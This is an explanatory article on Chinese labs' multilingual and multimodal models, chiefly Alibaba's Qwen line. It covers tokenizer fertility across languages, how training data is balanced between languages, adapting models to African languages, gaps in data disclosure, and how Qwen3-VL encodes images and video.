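# Multilingual and multimodal models from Chinese labs: training, alignment and evaluation outside English

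## The models and the labs that make them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. A multilingual model does this in many languages, and a multimodal model takes images, video or sound as well as text. Chinese companies publish many of the most widely used models of both kinds. The best documented are the Qwen models, which the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba has been releasing since 2023.

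### Basic terms

These models process text as tokens, units that range from a single byte to a whole word. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The Qwen team pretrained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, according to its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). A model that has only been pretrained can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then uses example answers, human preferences and rewards to teach it to follow instructions and to decline some of them. Alibaba often publishes both the pretrained and post-trained versions of a model. For example, Qwen offers the small pretrained model Qwen3.5-4B-Base for research and further training rather than direct conversation. The post-trained version is called Qwen3.5-4B.

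Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, called its parameters or weights. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The licence sets out what users may legally do with it. Apache 2.0, which Alibaba uses for many Qwen models, permits commercial use and modification.

Many of the large Chinese models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's biggest Qwen3 model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, contains 128 blocks called experts and sends each token through 8 of them, so 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters are active at a time. This reduces the computation needed to run a very large model, but whoever runs it still has to store all of it.

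Qwen3 also added a thinking mode, in which the model writes out a chain of reasoning before answering. Users of the previous generation had to switch to a separate reasoning model for that. With Qwen3, they can turn thinking on or off within one model and limit how many tokens the thinking uses.

A low-resource language has little digital text to train on, however many people speak it. Hausa is usually considered low-resource, though it has tens of millions of speakers. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models on equal terms.

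### The Qwen line

Since 2024, Alibaba has added languages to Qwen and moved image and video support from separate models into the main one. A dash in the table marks a model whose launch coverage doesn't include the number of supported languages.

| Model | Date | Languages listed | Input | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 29 | text (images and video in a separate model, Qwen2.5-VL) | open |
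| Qwen3 | May 2025 (technical report) | 119 | text | open, Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL and Qwen3-Omni | September 2025 | no new count for text | images and video; Omni also takes sound | open |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | 201 | text, images, video | open |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | – | text, images, video; text only in the download | open, custom licence |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | – | text, images, video | closed |
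| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 4 December 2026 | – | text, images, video | open, Apache 2.0 |

Qwen3.5 brought major changes in both languages and media. Alibaba (2026) calls it "natively multimodal", meaning that the model learned from text, images and video together. It reads all three and writes text. Alibaba also reports an increase from 119 to 201 languages and dialects, and gives Hawaiian, Fijian and "Niger-Congo languages" as examples of the additions. Niger-Congo is a family of well over a thousand languages, so the label doesn't show whether a particular one, such as Shona or Ewe, is included.

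From late 2025, Alibaba kept the weights of its top models closed, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. Qwen3.8-Max then became the first Max model with published weights, according to 박 (2026), in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, a Korean summary of the later Qwen4-Max launch. The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3.8-Max, its most capable model, closing on Moonshot in size* describes a model that handles text, images and video, with prompts of up to a million tokens. The downloadable version lacks both the vision input and the million-token window, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* points out, and its licence puts conditions on large commercial users. Outside researchers who want to study how Qwen3.8-Max treats an image must use Alibaba's service. Alibaba released the smaller Qwen3.8-27B in full under Apache 2.0.

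Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and is available only through Alibaba's own services. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presents the closed weights as a break with earlier flagships. But Qwen3.7-Max was also closed, so this looks more like a return to earlier practice, with the open Qwen3.8-Max as the exception. Eighteen days later Alibaba released the weights of the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes as a model for local use, coding and long agent tasks. Qwen's Hugging Face page lists 57 billion parameters for this model, presumably because the 35 billion in its name excludes an added lookup table for short runs of tokens.

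The launch coverage of Qwen4 does not give the number of languages it supports. 陈 (2026), in *豆包工作上线“工作台”功能；阿里巴巴发布全新一代基座大模型Qwen4-Max*, reports Qwen4-Max's size, built-in vision and context length. TechNode and a Japanese news digest, らぼまる's *Qwen4-35B-A3B、Hugging Faceに公開 マルチモーダルMoE* (2026), report the same details for the smaller model. The best available figure is the 201 languages supported by Qwen3.5, but applying it to Qwen4 is an assumption.

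### The other labs

Moonshot AI, the start-up that makes the Kimi models, is one of Alibaba's main domestic rivals. Its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company called it the largest open model in the world, according to Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1, beat Qwen4-Max by 67.2 to 48.5 on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, in charts that Alibaba published and Stan cites. The other Chinese models that Alibaba compared with Qwen4-Max before post-training were DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. MiniMax released M4 in the first days of December 2026, with 2.74 trillion parameters and a million-token context, according to らぼまる. Tencent's Hy4 flash, released the same day as Qwen4-Max, is far smaller, with 12 billion active parameters. Two other organizations are important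 for work on languages and images: Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute known for its InternVL vision-language models, and the search company Baidu, which makes the ERNIE family.

Support for image input varies among these models. 陈 lists Hy4 flash as multimodal. Users of Kimi K3.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M4 should check the documentation for the exact version, because the hosted and downloadable versions of a model can differ, as they do for Qwen3.8-Max.

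### Why they matter outside China

Most of these models are free to download, and developers elsewhere build on them. Over 80% of Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters carry fairly permissive licences, according to figures in 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026) from Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main site for sharing models. Their performance also attracts developers. The leading open models reach scores similar to those of closed models two to five months later, and cost about a tenth as much in some uses, according to Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report, covered in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026).

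Hugging Face counted more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen models in the six months to mid-August 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. But a download is a request for files, and one automated system can make thousands of them. The number of derivatives, models that other people have made by modifying Qwen, is a better measure of how much others depend on Qwen. Hugging Face's autumn report gives a figure above 170,000. Zhang also gives the Qwen team's own figure, which is above 300,000. The lower figure is safer because it comes from the site that hosts the models, not the company that benefits.

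Alibaba's choices about language affect the models that other developers build from Qwen. A developer in Nairobi who adapts Qwen for Swahili inherits whatever Swahili the model learned in pretraining and whatever refusals it learned in post-training. Further training can improve or damage either.

### Supported, tested, and tested for safety

Alibaba claims little when it lists a language as supported. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes adding pretraining text in more languages, which raised the number supported from 29 to 119, but sets no minimum score for them. Qwen (2025) promises high-quality translation in 92 languages from Qwen-MT, a translation model built on Qwen3. Alibaba's live speech translation model of September 2025 covers 18 languages and can speak 10, according to the summary in besthub.dev's *Inside Qwen’s Midnight Release*.

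A tested language is one with a published benchmark score. Models with the same list of supported languages can score very differently. Every Qwen3 model was pretrained on data in the same 119 languages. On INCLUDE, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions from many countries in their own languages, the smallest model scored 34.3, the 8-billion-parameter model 59.4 and the largest 73.5, all before post-training. Guessing among four options would score about 25, so the smallest model did little better than chance.

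Those scores are also averages. The team tested the pretrained models on fifteen benchmarks, three of them multilingual, and its tables give a single figure for each, so a score of 73.5 does not show whether the model does well in Greek and badly in Nepali. INCLUDE is the only one of the fifteen on which the largest Qwen3 model scored below DeepSeek-V3, which got 75.2, so strength on English-heavy tests did not guarantee a lead on this one. There is even less evidence for Qwen4-Max at this stage of training, because the in-house comparison of pretrained models that 박 describes covers knowledge, code, question answering and science but has no separate category for languages.

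To test a model's safety in a language, evaluators have to give it harmful requests in that language and record whether it refuses, then give it harmless ones and record whether it still helps. Exam scores do not measure this. A model with very poor Fijian may look safe in Fijian because its answers are useless, and better training in the language could make its answers to harmful requests useful without making it refuse any more of them.

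Safety work during training does not replace testing a model's outputs in each language. The Qwen team labelled more than 30 trillion tokens of pretraining text for safety and other qualities, which helps decide what the model is trained on but does not measure how it responds. According to Stan, Alibaba describes its safety work for Qwen4-Max by subject, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A list of subjects does not show whether a refusal that holds in Chinese or English also holds in Hawaiian.

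## Tokenizers and multilingual pretraining data

Before pretraining, a developer must choose a tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens and back. Its vocabulary is the list of all the tokens the model can read or write. Changing this list later means retraining at least part of the model, so a language that the vocabulary covers badly tends to stay badly covered. The developer must also decide how much text in each language to train on. Anyone can download Qwen's tokenizer and measure how well it covers a language, but Alibaba does not disclose how much text in each language it uses to train Qwen.

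### Building the vocabulary

Qwen's tokenizer uses byte-level byte-pair encoding. Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the usual standard, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and a Greek or Cyrillic letter takes two. Most Chinese characters take three, and so do the letters of Devanagari, the script of Hindi. The 256 possible bytes are the first entries in the vocabulary. Software then adds longer ones:

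1. It takes a large sample of text, divides it roughly into words and writes each word as a string of bytes.
2. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs.
3. It makes the most frequent pair a new token and joins that pair wherever it occurs in the sample.
4. It counts again and keeps merging until the vocabulary reaches the size that the developer chose.

The tokenizer splits new text into bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them. It can represent any text because every byte is in the vocabulary, but text that few merges apply to takes many tokens.

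Suppose the sample contains the English word "the" a million times and the Greek word "και", meaning "and", a thousand times. Two merges turn "the" into a single token, first t with h and then th with e, and both happen early because the pairs are so common. "Και" has only three letters but takes six bytes, so it needs five merges. The merges that complete a single letter come first, because the same letters recur in other Greek words. The merges that join letters happen only after those of more frequent pairs from the English, Chinese and computer code in the sample. If the vocabulary fills up before Greek letters start to merge with each other, "και" takes three tokens, or up to six if some of its letters are still split into bytes.

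Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,669 entries, shared by all human and programming languages. Apart from single bytes and a few control markers, every entry comes from merging shorter ones. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, shows how poorly this vocabulary covers Ukrainian. Qwen3 splits the 16-letter Ukrainian word for "responsibility" into nine tokens, six of them single letters. Meta's Llama 3.3 uses four, which roughly match the parts that make up the word. Over 12 legal terms, Qwen3 averaged 6.6 tokens per term, compared with 3.5 for Llama 4, the best tokenizer. Llama 3.3 has a smaller vocabulary than Qwen3, about 128,000 entries, so vocabulary size can't fully explain the difference. Ovcharov attributes it to the small number of Qwen merges that involve Cyrillic.

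Qwen3's vocabulary is also older than the model. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* cites Qwen's 2023 tokenizer, and *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) found that the tokenizers of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-8B gave identical output on all 1,000 test texts. Those texts are in Latin script, so they would not reveal a change in another script. Still, Alibaba appears to have gone from 29 supported languages to 119 without adding vocabulary for the new ones.

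### Fertility and its costs

Fertility is the number of tokens in a text divided by the number of words. The table lists Qwen3's fertility beside the lowest fertility of any other tokenizer in the same comparison. Ovcharov measured fertility on English, Greek and two kinds of Ukrainian text. The legal figures come from a companion study, *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), and the Nepali figures come from *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*.

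| Text | Qwen3, tokens per word | Lowest other tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| English, news | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Nepali in Latin letters | 3.00 | 2.72 (Gemma 2) |
| Ukrainian, news | 3.62 | 2.16 (Llama 4) |
| Ukrainian, legal | 3.90 | 2.43 (Llama 4) |
| Ukrainian, Wikipedia | 3.97 | 2.52 (Llama 4) |
| Greek, news | 5.73 | 2.29 (Llama 4) |

The news texts are translations of the same sentences, so differences between those rows are not due to subject matter. Greek is the outlier because Qwen3 uses 5.73 tokens per word, while the other five tokenizers use between 2.3 and 3.0. At that rate, Qwen3 must often use about one token per letter. Highly inflected languages need more tokens partly because their long words have more parts. But Ukrainian needs 15–18% more tokens per word than Polish or Czech, averaged over the six tokenizers, even though its grammar is about as complex. Ovcharov takes this as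 a sign that developers had too little Ukrainian text.

Providers charge by the token, so the price of a word is the price of a token multiplied by the fertility. A Ukrainian court ruling of 1,000 words comes to about 3,900 tokens with Qwen3, 60% more than the 2,430 with Llama 4. Qwen3 may still be cheaper, because providers charge different rates per token. Whatever the rate, a Qwen3 customer writing in Greek pays nearly five times as much per word as one writing in English.

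The context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, shrinks by the same factor. Most Qwen3 models have a window of 128,000 tokens, which holds about 104,000 words of English but only 22,000 of Greek. Answers also take longer to generate, because the model produces one token at a time.

For the same number of pretraining tokens, a model sees less text in languages that its tokenizer splits into smaller pieces. A billion tokens of English contain roughly 810 million words, while a billion of Greek contain roughly 175 million. When a tokenizer splits words into letters, many of the model's training predictions only complete a word that is already obvious. Gubler (2026) describes this as less effective learning per training step in *Tokka-Bench*, a comparison of seven tokenizers in 100 languages.

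Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese do not put spaces between words, so tokens per word (fertility) has no clear meaning for them. *Beyond Fertility* (2025) reports that Chinese has the highest fertility of the languages it compares, and attributes this to the script and the missing word boundaries. Gubler counts tokens per character instead and gets 0.67 for Chinese with Moonshot's Kimi K2, which means the average token covers more than one character. Neither figure should be ranked against tokens per word in Greek. It is sounder to compare languages by counting tokens in translations of the same sentences, and to compare tokenizers within one language.

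### Does high fertility make a model worse?

Splitting a language into more tokens makes a model more expensive to use in that language. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on dialogue games in 30 languages and recorded the costs. The median language other than English cost 31% more than English, and its scores were 10% lower. For Qwen3.6-35B, a later model than those in the table, the full set of games cost $1.93 in English, $3.16 in Greek and $5.16 in Irish. Irish cost 2.7 times as much as English but needs less than twice as many tokens per word in Ovcharov's measurements, so the tokenizer probably explains only part of the difference. The cost also depends on how much the model writes and how long a game lasts.

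The evidence that higher fertility lowers quality is much weaker. Claude Opus 4.8 used about 50% more tokens per word than the median model in those games and still had the second-highest average score. In the Nepali experiments, Gemma 2 had the lowest fertility of the three fine-tuned models and performed worst. But the models differ in size and developer, so comparing them is a poor test of the tokenizer alone. Lowercasing the text also changed fertility by 13–14%, more than the difference between the highest and lowest of the three models.

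*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) separates the effects of the tokenizer and the training data more directly. It measures how strongly a pattern associated with the assistant persona appears inside Qwen3-32B in different languages. A language's share of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, predicted the pattern's strength even after controlling for fertility. Fertility did not help predict strength after controlling for web share, though it still had a small association with how closely the pattern resembled the English one. The result concerns one internal measurement, not test scores, but it fits the view that high fertility is mostly a symptom of having little text, and that the lack of text causes most of the model's weakness in those languages.

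### A larger vocabulary in Qwen3.5

Qwen3.5 has a vocabulary of about 250,000 entries. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement, this makes encoding and decoding 10–60% more efficient in most languages. The company does not list the languages or say how it measures efficiency. If efficiency means text per token, a 60% gain would cut the number of tokens by 37.5% and bring Greek down from 5.73 tokens per word to about 3.6.

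The real improvement in Greek may be larger. Hakimov and colleagues place Greek in a group of languages that take 2.6–3.1 tokens per word, and describe the pattern as nearly identical across providers. The models they tested included Qwen3.6, which presumably inherited Qwen3.5's tokenizer. They used different text, so the two Greek figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap as wide as Qwen3's would have stood out.

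Adding vocabulary entries helps most if the developer assigns them to the languages that lack them. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) reports on one design at several sizes. It needed fewer tokens than GPT-4o's tokenizer in 50 languages with 65,536 entries, and in about 170 with 262,144. Vocabulary size predicts efficiency much less well across different designs. Gubler found that Google's Gemma 3, with 262,000 entries, averages about as many bytes per token as OpenAI's gpt-oss, with 200,000. Kimi K2, which has 164,000 entries, more than Qwen3, averages far fewer bytes per token over many languages than Gemma 3 or gpt-oss, because Moonshot concentrated its entries on Chinese and related scripts.

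A large vocabulary also adds parameters, because the model stores a list of numbers for every entry. With 1,000 numbers per entry, 250,000 entries need 250 million parameters. That is a negligible share of a model with 397 billion parameters, but it would be a large share of one the size of Qwen3-0.6B. The Qwen team already saves parameters in its three smallest Qwen3 models by using the same table to read and write tokens.

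Developers who adapt an open model can add entries for their own languages to its tokenizer. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes doing this for eight Indian languages. Average fertility fell from 3.55 to 2.18, with drops ranging from 19% in Hindi to 47% in Gujarati. A larger extension lowered fertility further, but the developers dropped it because it needed a second table of parameters and made one language worse.

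### Where Qwen3's text comes from

Alibaba collected twice as many tokens for Qwen3 as for Qwen2.5. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* names two methods that each added trillions of tokens.

The team used a version of its image-reading model, Qwen2.5-VL, to extract text from a large number of PDF-like documents, then used Qwen2.5 to clean it up. This gives access to books and reports that never appeared as web pages, which could matter a lot for languages with few websites. But the quality of the text depends on how well the older models handled each language. A mistake in reading an unfamiliar script may survive the cleaning, or the cleaning may replace it with fluent but wrong text. The team reports no error rates by language.

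The second method was to have models write new text. Qwen2.5 and its specialised versions for mathematics and programming produced textbooks, questions with answers, instructions and code in dozens of subjects. The team does not state how much of this was in languages other than English and Chinese.

The Qwen team chose among this material using a system that labels text by educational value, field, domain and safety, which it applied to more than 30 trillion tokens. Developers commonly set the mixture by source, such as one share from encyclopedias and another from code. The Qwen team instead used the labels to set it at the level of single documents, and tested different mixtures by training small models on them. The team says the system is multilingual, but its accuracy in each language is unknown. If it undervalues good Yoruba writing, the filter will remove useful text from a language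 that has little of it.

Pretraining then ran in three stages:

| Stage | Tokens | Length of each training text | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | over 30 trillion | 4,096 tokens | language and general knowledge, in 119 languages and dialects |
| Reasoning | about 5 trillion | 4,096 tokens | more science, technology, mathematics, code, reasoning and synthetic text |
| Long context | hundreds of billions | 32,768 tokens | mostly long documents |

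The general stage covers the 119 languages. In the reasoning stage the team raised the share of science, code and synthetic text, so the share of everything else must have fallen. The smaller languages probably lost more than English did, since most code and technical writing uses English, but the team could have offset this with synthetic text in other languages. In the last stage, three quarters of the material was texts longer than 16,384 tokens. Because Greek has high fertility, it takes under 3,000 words for a Greek document to pass that length, compared with over 13,000 for an English one.

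Much less is public about Qwen3.5. Alibaba Cloud mentions more text paired with images, stricter filtering and "enriched" data in Chinese, English and other languages, but gives no total.

### Dividing training between languages

A developer who trains on text in proportion to what is available will produce a model that mostly learns English. The standard remedy is to sample each language according to a power of its size:

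p_i = n_i^a / (n_1^a + n_2^a + … )

Here n_i is the amount of text in language i, p_i is its share of training, and a is a number between 0 and 1. Each language's share of training equals its share of the available text when a = 1, and all languages get the same share when a = 0. Values in between raise the shares of languages with little text and lower the shares of those with a lot.

A training run of 300 billion tokens might draw on 1,000 billion tokens of English, 50 billion of Hindi and 0.5 billion of Yoruba. Raising each amount, in billions, to the power a = 0.3 gives 7.94, 3.23 and 0.81, which add up to 11.99. Yoruba's share is 0.81 divided by 11.99, or 6.8%.

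| a | English | Hindi | Yoruba | Passes through the Yoruba text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0.05% | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 88.7% | 10.9% | 0.4% | 2.6 |
| 0.3 | 66.3% | 27.0% | 6.8% | 41 |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 200 |

At a = 1, the model trains on less than a third of the available Yoruba text. At a = 0.3, it trains on 20 billion tokens of Yoruba, but only by repeating the same half-billion tokens about 40 times, and it covers just a fifth of the English text, in a single pass.

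Repeated text is worth less each time. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, a study of 774 multilingual training runs, express this with a formula. If a language has U different tokens and the model trains on D tokens by repeating them, the training is worth as much as

U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

tokens of fresh text. The number λ sets how fast the value fades, and the researchers estimate it from their runs. With λ at 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, 41 passes would be worth about 11 passes of fresh text, and further repetition would add almost nothing. Their results for Hindi and Swahili show the effect, with progress slowing after many repetitions.

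An alternative called UniMax divides the training budget evenly between languages but limits how many passes it makes over each language's text. When a language reaches the limit, the rest of its share goes to the others. In the example, a limit of five passes would give Yoruba 2.5 billion tokens, or 0.8% of training, and English and Hindi nearly 149 billion each.

Both methods depend on how the developer counts text. If n_i is measured in tokens, a language that the tokenizer splits into small pieces appears to have more text than it does. The mixing rule then gives that language a larger share of the tokens, though the share contains fewer words than its size suggests.

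Alibaba does not publish the language proportions in Qwen's training data or a value for *a*. It may not even use this rule, since the team describes a mixture based on labels for individual documents. Outsiders can't tell whether Qwen3 was trained on its Yoruba text once, 40 times or hardly at all.

### What languages gain and lose from each other

Training on text in one language can improve a model's performance in another. This effect, called cross-lingual transfer, is the main reason to hope that a model can learn a language that has little training text. But adding languages can also make a model worse at each one, because they share a limited number of parameters. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality.

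Longpre and colleagues measured how much training on language A helps or hurts a model's ability to predict text in language B. They trained one model on 42 billion tokens of B, then counted how many tokens a second model, trained half on A and half on B, needed to predict B equally well. If the second model needs 84 billion tokens, it has used as much of B as the first, so A has made no difference and the score is zero. The score is positive if it needs fewer tokens and negative if it needs more. The researchers measured 80 pairs this way and estimated the rest of a grid of 38 languages from other training results.

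English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese, or Indonesian and Malay, helped each other. Sharing a script mattered more than belonging to the same family, perhaps because languages with the same letters can share tokens. But the average score was negative both for pairs with the same script (−0.23) and for other pairs (−0.39), so at this even split a randomly chosen partner does more harm than good, and a shared script only reduces the harm. How much one language helped another did not predict how much it was helped in return. Urdu and Pashto had strongly negative scores with every other language tested.

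The cost of adding languages turned out to be fairly mild. For K languages, a model with N parameters and D tokens of text per language, the researchers fitted the formula

loss = L + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

where loss is the model's average error in predicting text, L is the part that no amount of training removes, and A, B, α and β are constants. The positive exponent, 0.11, means that more languages need more parameters. The negative one, −0.04, means that each language needs slightly less text of its own, because it gets some help from the rest. To serve four times as many languages without getting worse at any, a developer needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text. That is 32% less text per language.

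Alibaba's move from 29 to 119 languages was almost exactly such a fourfold increase. Under the formula, this requires about 2.8 times as much text, but the Qwen team only doubled its text. Expanding to 201 languages requires another 46% more text and 14% more parameters. These figures are rough guides at best, because the largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters and the formula assumes an equal amount of training in every language, which Qwen almost certainly does not have. Giving a new language a tiny share of the text has little effect on the model's other languages, but the model also learns little of the new one.

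In tests on models with 2 billion parameters, training an existing multilingual model further on one language gave better results than training from scratch up to a budget of 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Above that, training from scratch was better. Few low-resource languages have anything close to 144 billion tokens, so their developers should nearly always start from a model such as Qwen.

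### Adding African languages to Qwen

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AfriqueLLM*, adapted several open models to 20 African languages by continuing their pretraining on about 26 billion tokens. These included some English, French, Portuguese and Arabic to keep the models from forgetting those languages. They used UniMax to balance the languages, cutting Afrikaans from 5.3 billion tokens to 1.07 billion and repeating Yoruba's 258 million until it reached 1.03 billion. They then tested the models on seven tasks, including mathematics, reading comprehension and translation.

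| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 31.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 46.0 | 57.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 33.5 | 59.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.3 | 47.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 | 49.4 |

Qwen 3 started near the bottom and made the largest gains. Of the 20 languages, it officially covered only Afrikaans, Swahili and some forms of Arabic. The 8-billion-parameter version's score rose from 24.6 to 61.7 in Hausa and from 24.8 to 55.0 in Yoruba. Its English score barely changed, while Llama 3.1's fell by 11%. Yu and colleagues conclude that general ability in the starting model matters more than prior knowledge of the languages. The comparison between Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 fits that conclusion, but the two families differ in so many ways that the experiment can't show which difference is responsible.

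The choice of data for the extra training also mattered. Training on African-language text alone made Gemma 3 12B better at translation but slightly worse at mathematics and general knowledge. The researchers then added about 2 billion tokens of code and mathematics and 324 million tokens of text that GPT-4.1 had translated into African languages. The mathematics score rose from 23.8 to 30.9, and general knowledge recovered. Adding matching English and African-language sentence pairs from an existing collection slightly lowered the mathematics score. The researchers suspect that the pairs were too noisy for a model of this size, even after filtering.

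Before the extra training, Qwen 3.5 4B scored 14.5 points higher than Qwen 3 4B. Yu and colleagues attribute this lead to its wider language coverage and treat the two models as having the same architecture. But Alibaba Cloud describes a new architecture for Qwen3.5, along with more data and the larger vocabulary, so coverage is unlikely to account for the whole difference. After the extra training, the gap shrank to 2.2 points, so the better start made little difference to the final result.

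Despite its better start, Qwen 3.5 4B did not improve in languages missing from the extra training. Its score on Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof was 32.3 before it was trained on the 20 other African languages and 32.0 after. When the researchers added 30 new languages, including these five, the score rose to 48.6 and the average for the original 20 stayed at 58.3. A modest amount of text in the language itself therefore helped far more than transfer from other languages, which had almost no effect. The larger Qwen 3 models had made small gains of 4.4 and 2.7 points in unseen languages, so transfer between African languages is not always zero.

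Alibaba counts "Niger-Congo languages" among the additions in Qwen3.5's list of 201 languages, and all five of these languages belong to that family. But Qwen 3.5 4B's starting score of 32.3 in them was about the same as Qwen 3 4B's score in the 20 larger languages, most of which Qwen 3 did not support. Either Alibaba added other Niger-Congo languages, or it had too little text in these five to make much difference to a small model.

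### What Alibaba does not disclose

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models compares AI companies in its Foundation Model Transparency Index. For the December 2025 edition, its *Alibaba Transparency Report* assessed Alibaba mainly on the Qwen3 report. The first 16 questions cover the origin, processing and size of the training data, and each adequate answer earns one point. Alibaba earned three of these 16 points, for naming the models that produced its synthetic text, explaining the purpose of that text, and stating the total size of the training data.

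Alibaba does not name the public datasets it used, identify its web crawler or explain how a website can opt out. It describes its labels and filters too generally for anyone to repeat the process. The privacy policy of its chatbot, Qwen Chat, allows it to use "de-identified user content" to improve its models, but does not state how much of this goes into training. Stanford CRFM also found signs of a licensing deal between Alibaba and China Media Group, the state broadcaster. Alibaba's own documentation does not mention the deal.

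Some of these gaps matter more outside English. If a newspaper is one of the few large sources of text in a small language, its owners have no published way to find out whether Qwen was trained on it. Conversations from Qwen Chat would favour the languages its users write in. Readers also cannot tell from a total of 36 trillion tokens how much text is in any one language. Even 0.001% of that total would be 360 million tokens, more than the entire Yoruba collection that Yu and colleagues assembled.

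Researchers have to infer what a model was trained on from its test results. Yu and colleagues could only hypothesise that Qwen 3.5 was trained on more African languages than Qwen 3, based on its longer list of supported languages and better scores.

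## How images, video and speech are added

A language model looks up each token in a table to get a vector (a list of thousands of numbers), and does all its later work on these vectors. It can therefore take in a photograph or a recording if another network converts it into vectors of the same length. Qwen models use a vision encoder for images and video and an audio encoder for sound. The language model then has to learn to interpret the new vectors, and Alibaba has tried training it to do this both during and after text pretraining.

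### From a photograph to an answer

Suppose a visitor to Bangkok photographs a sign that reads ห้ามจอด ("no parking") and asks Qwen3-VL in English what it means. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the system handles the request with a vision encoder, a small connecting network called a merger, and a Qwen3 language model.

The vision encoder divides the photograph into a grid of small squares called patches. A photograph of 1,024 by 768 pixels has 64 × 48 = 3,072 patches if each patch is 16 pixels wide. The encoder accepts images of different sizes and shapes, so it does not have to shrink them all to one small square. This helps with Thai, where small marks above and below the letters change the word. The first letter of ห้ามจอด carries a tone mark that could easily disappear in a shrunken image.

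Each patch becomes a vector. The encoder repeatedly updates each vector with information from the other patches, so the vector for a patch containing one stroke comes to reflect the letter around it. The Qwen team started from SigLIP-2, an encoder that Google published, and trained it further on images of varying resolution. The version in most Qwen3-VL models has about 400 million parameters, compared with up to 235 billion in the language model.

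The merger then compresses each block of 2 × 2 patches into one vector of the length the language model uses, which leaves 768 visual tokens. These tokens do not come from a fixed vocabulary, and their number depends only on the size of the image, so a photograph of Thai text produces as many tokens as a photograph of English text of the same size. The tokenizer does affect the number of tokens when the model writes text. If the model copies out the sign, the seven Thai characters take 21 bytes and could need up to 21 tokens.

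Fine detail can get lost in the encoder. Qwen3-VL therefore also takes vectors from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the vectors in the language model's first three layers, a technique called DeepStack that adds no tokens. When the Qwen team tested it on an internal model with 15 billion parameters, the average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 74.7 to 76.0. Scores on several tests of reading documents and charts rose by more than that, but nearly all of the benchmarks are in English.

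The language model also needs to know where each visual token belongs in the picture. Qwen models encode position by rotation. They treat a vector as a series of number pairs, each of which is an arrow on a plane, and turn each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares two tokens, a pair of arrows with lengths a and b and an original angle φ between them contributes

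a × b × cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

where m and n are the two positions and θ is the speed at which that pair turns. The result depends on the distance between the tokens, m − n, and not on where they stand in the sequence. Fast pairs separate neighbours, and slow pairs separate tokens that are far apart.

A text token needs only one position number, while a visual token has three, for time, row and column. The model encodes these positions by rotating pairs of numbers in the token's vector, with each pair using one of the three positions and some pairs rotating faster than others. Earlier Qwen models used the fastest pairs for time. Over a long video, those pairs complete many full rotations, so distant moments can look alike to the model. Qwen3-VL instead spreads time, row and column evenly across the fast and slow pairs. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), on a related model that also handles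 sound, gives the split as 24 pairs for time and 20 each for row and column.

Qwen3-VL inserts the time as ordinary text, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of video frames. The previous model encoded time in its position numbers. These became very large in long videos, and the method required training examples at many frame rates. To test the new method, the Qwen team hid one important frame in a long video and asked a question about it. The largest non-thinking model always answered correctly for videos of up to 30 minutes, and 99.5% of the time for videos of up to about two hours. However, the test only requires finding one conspicuous frame, which is much easier than following a two-hour argument.

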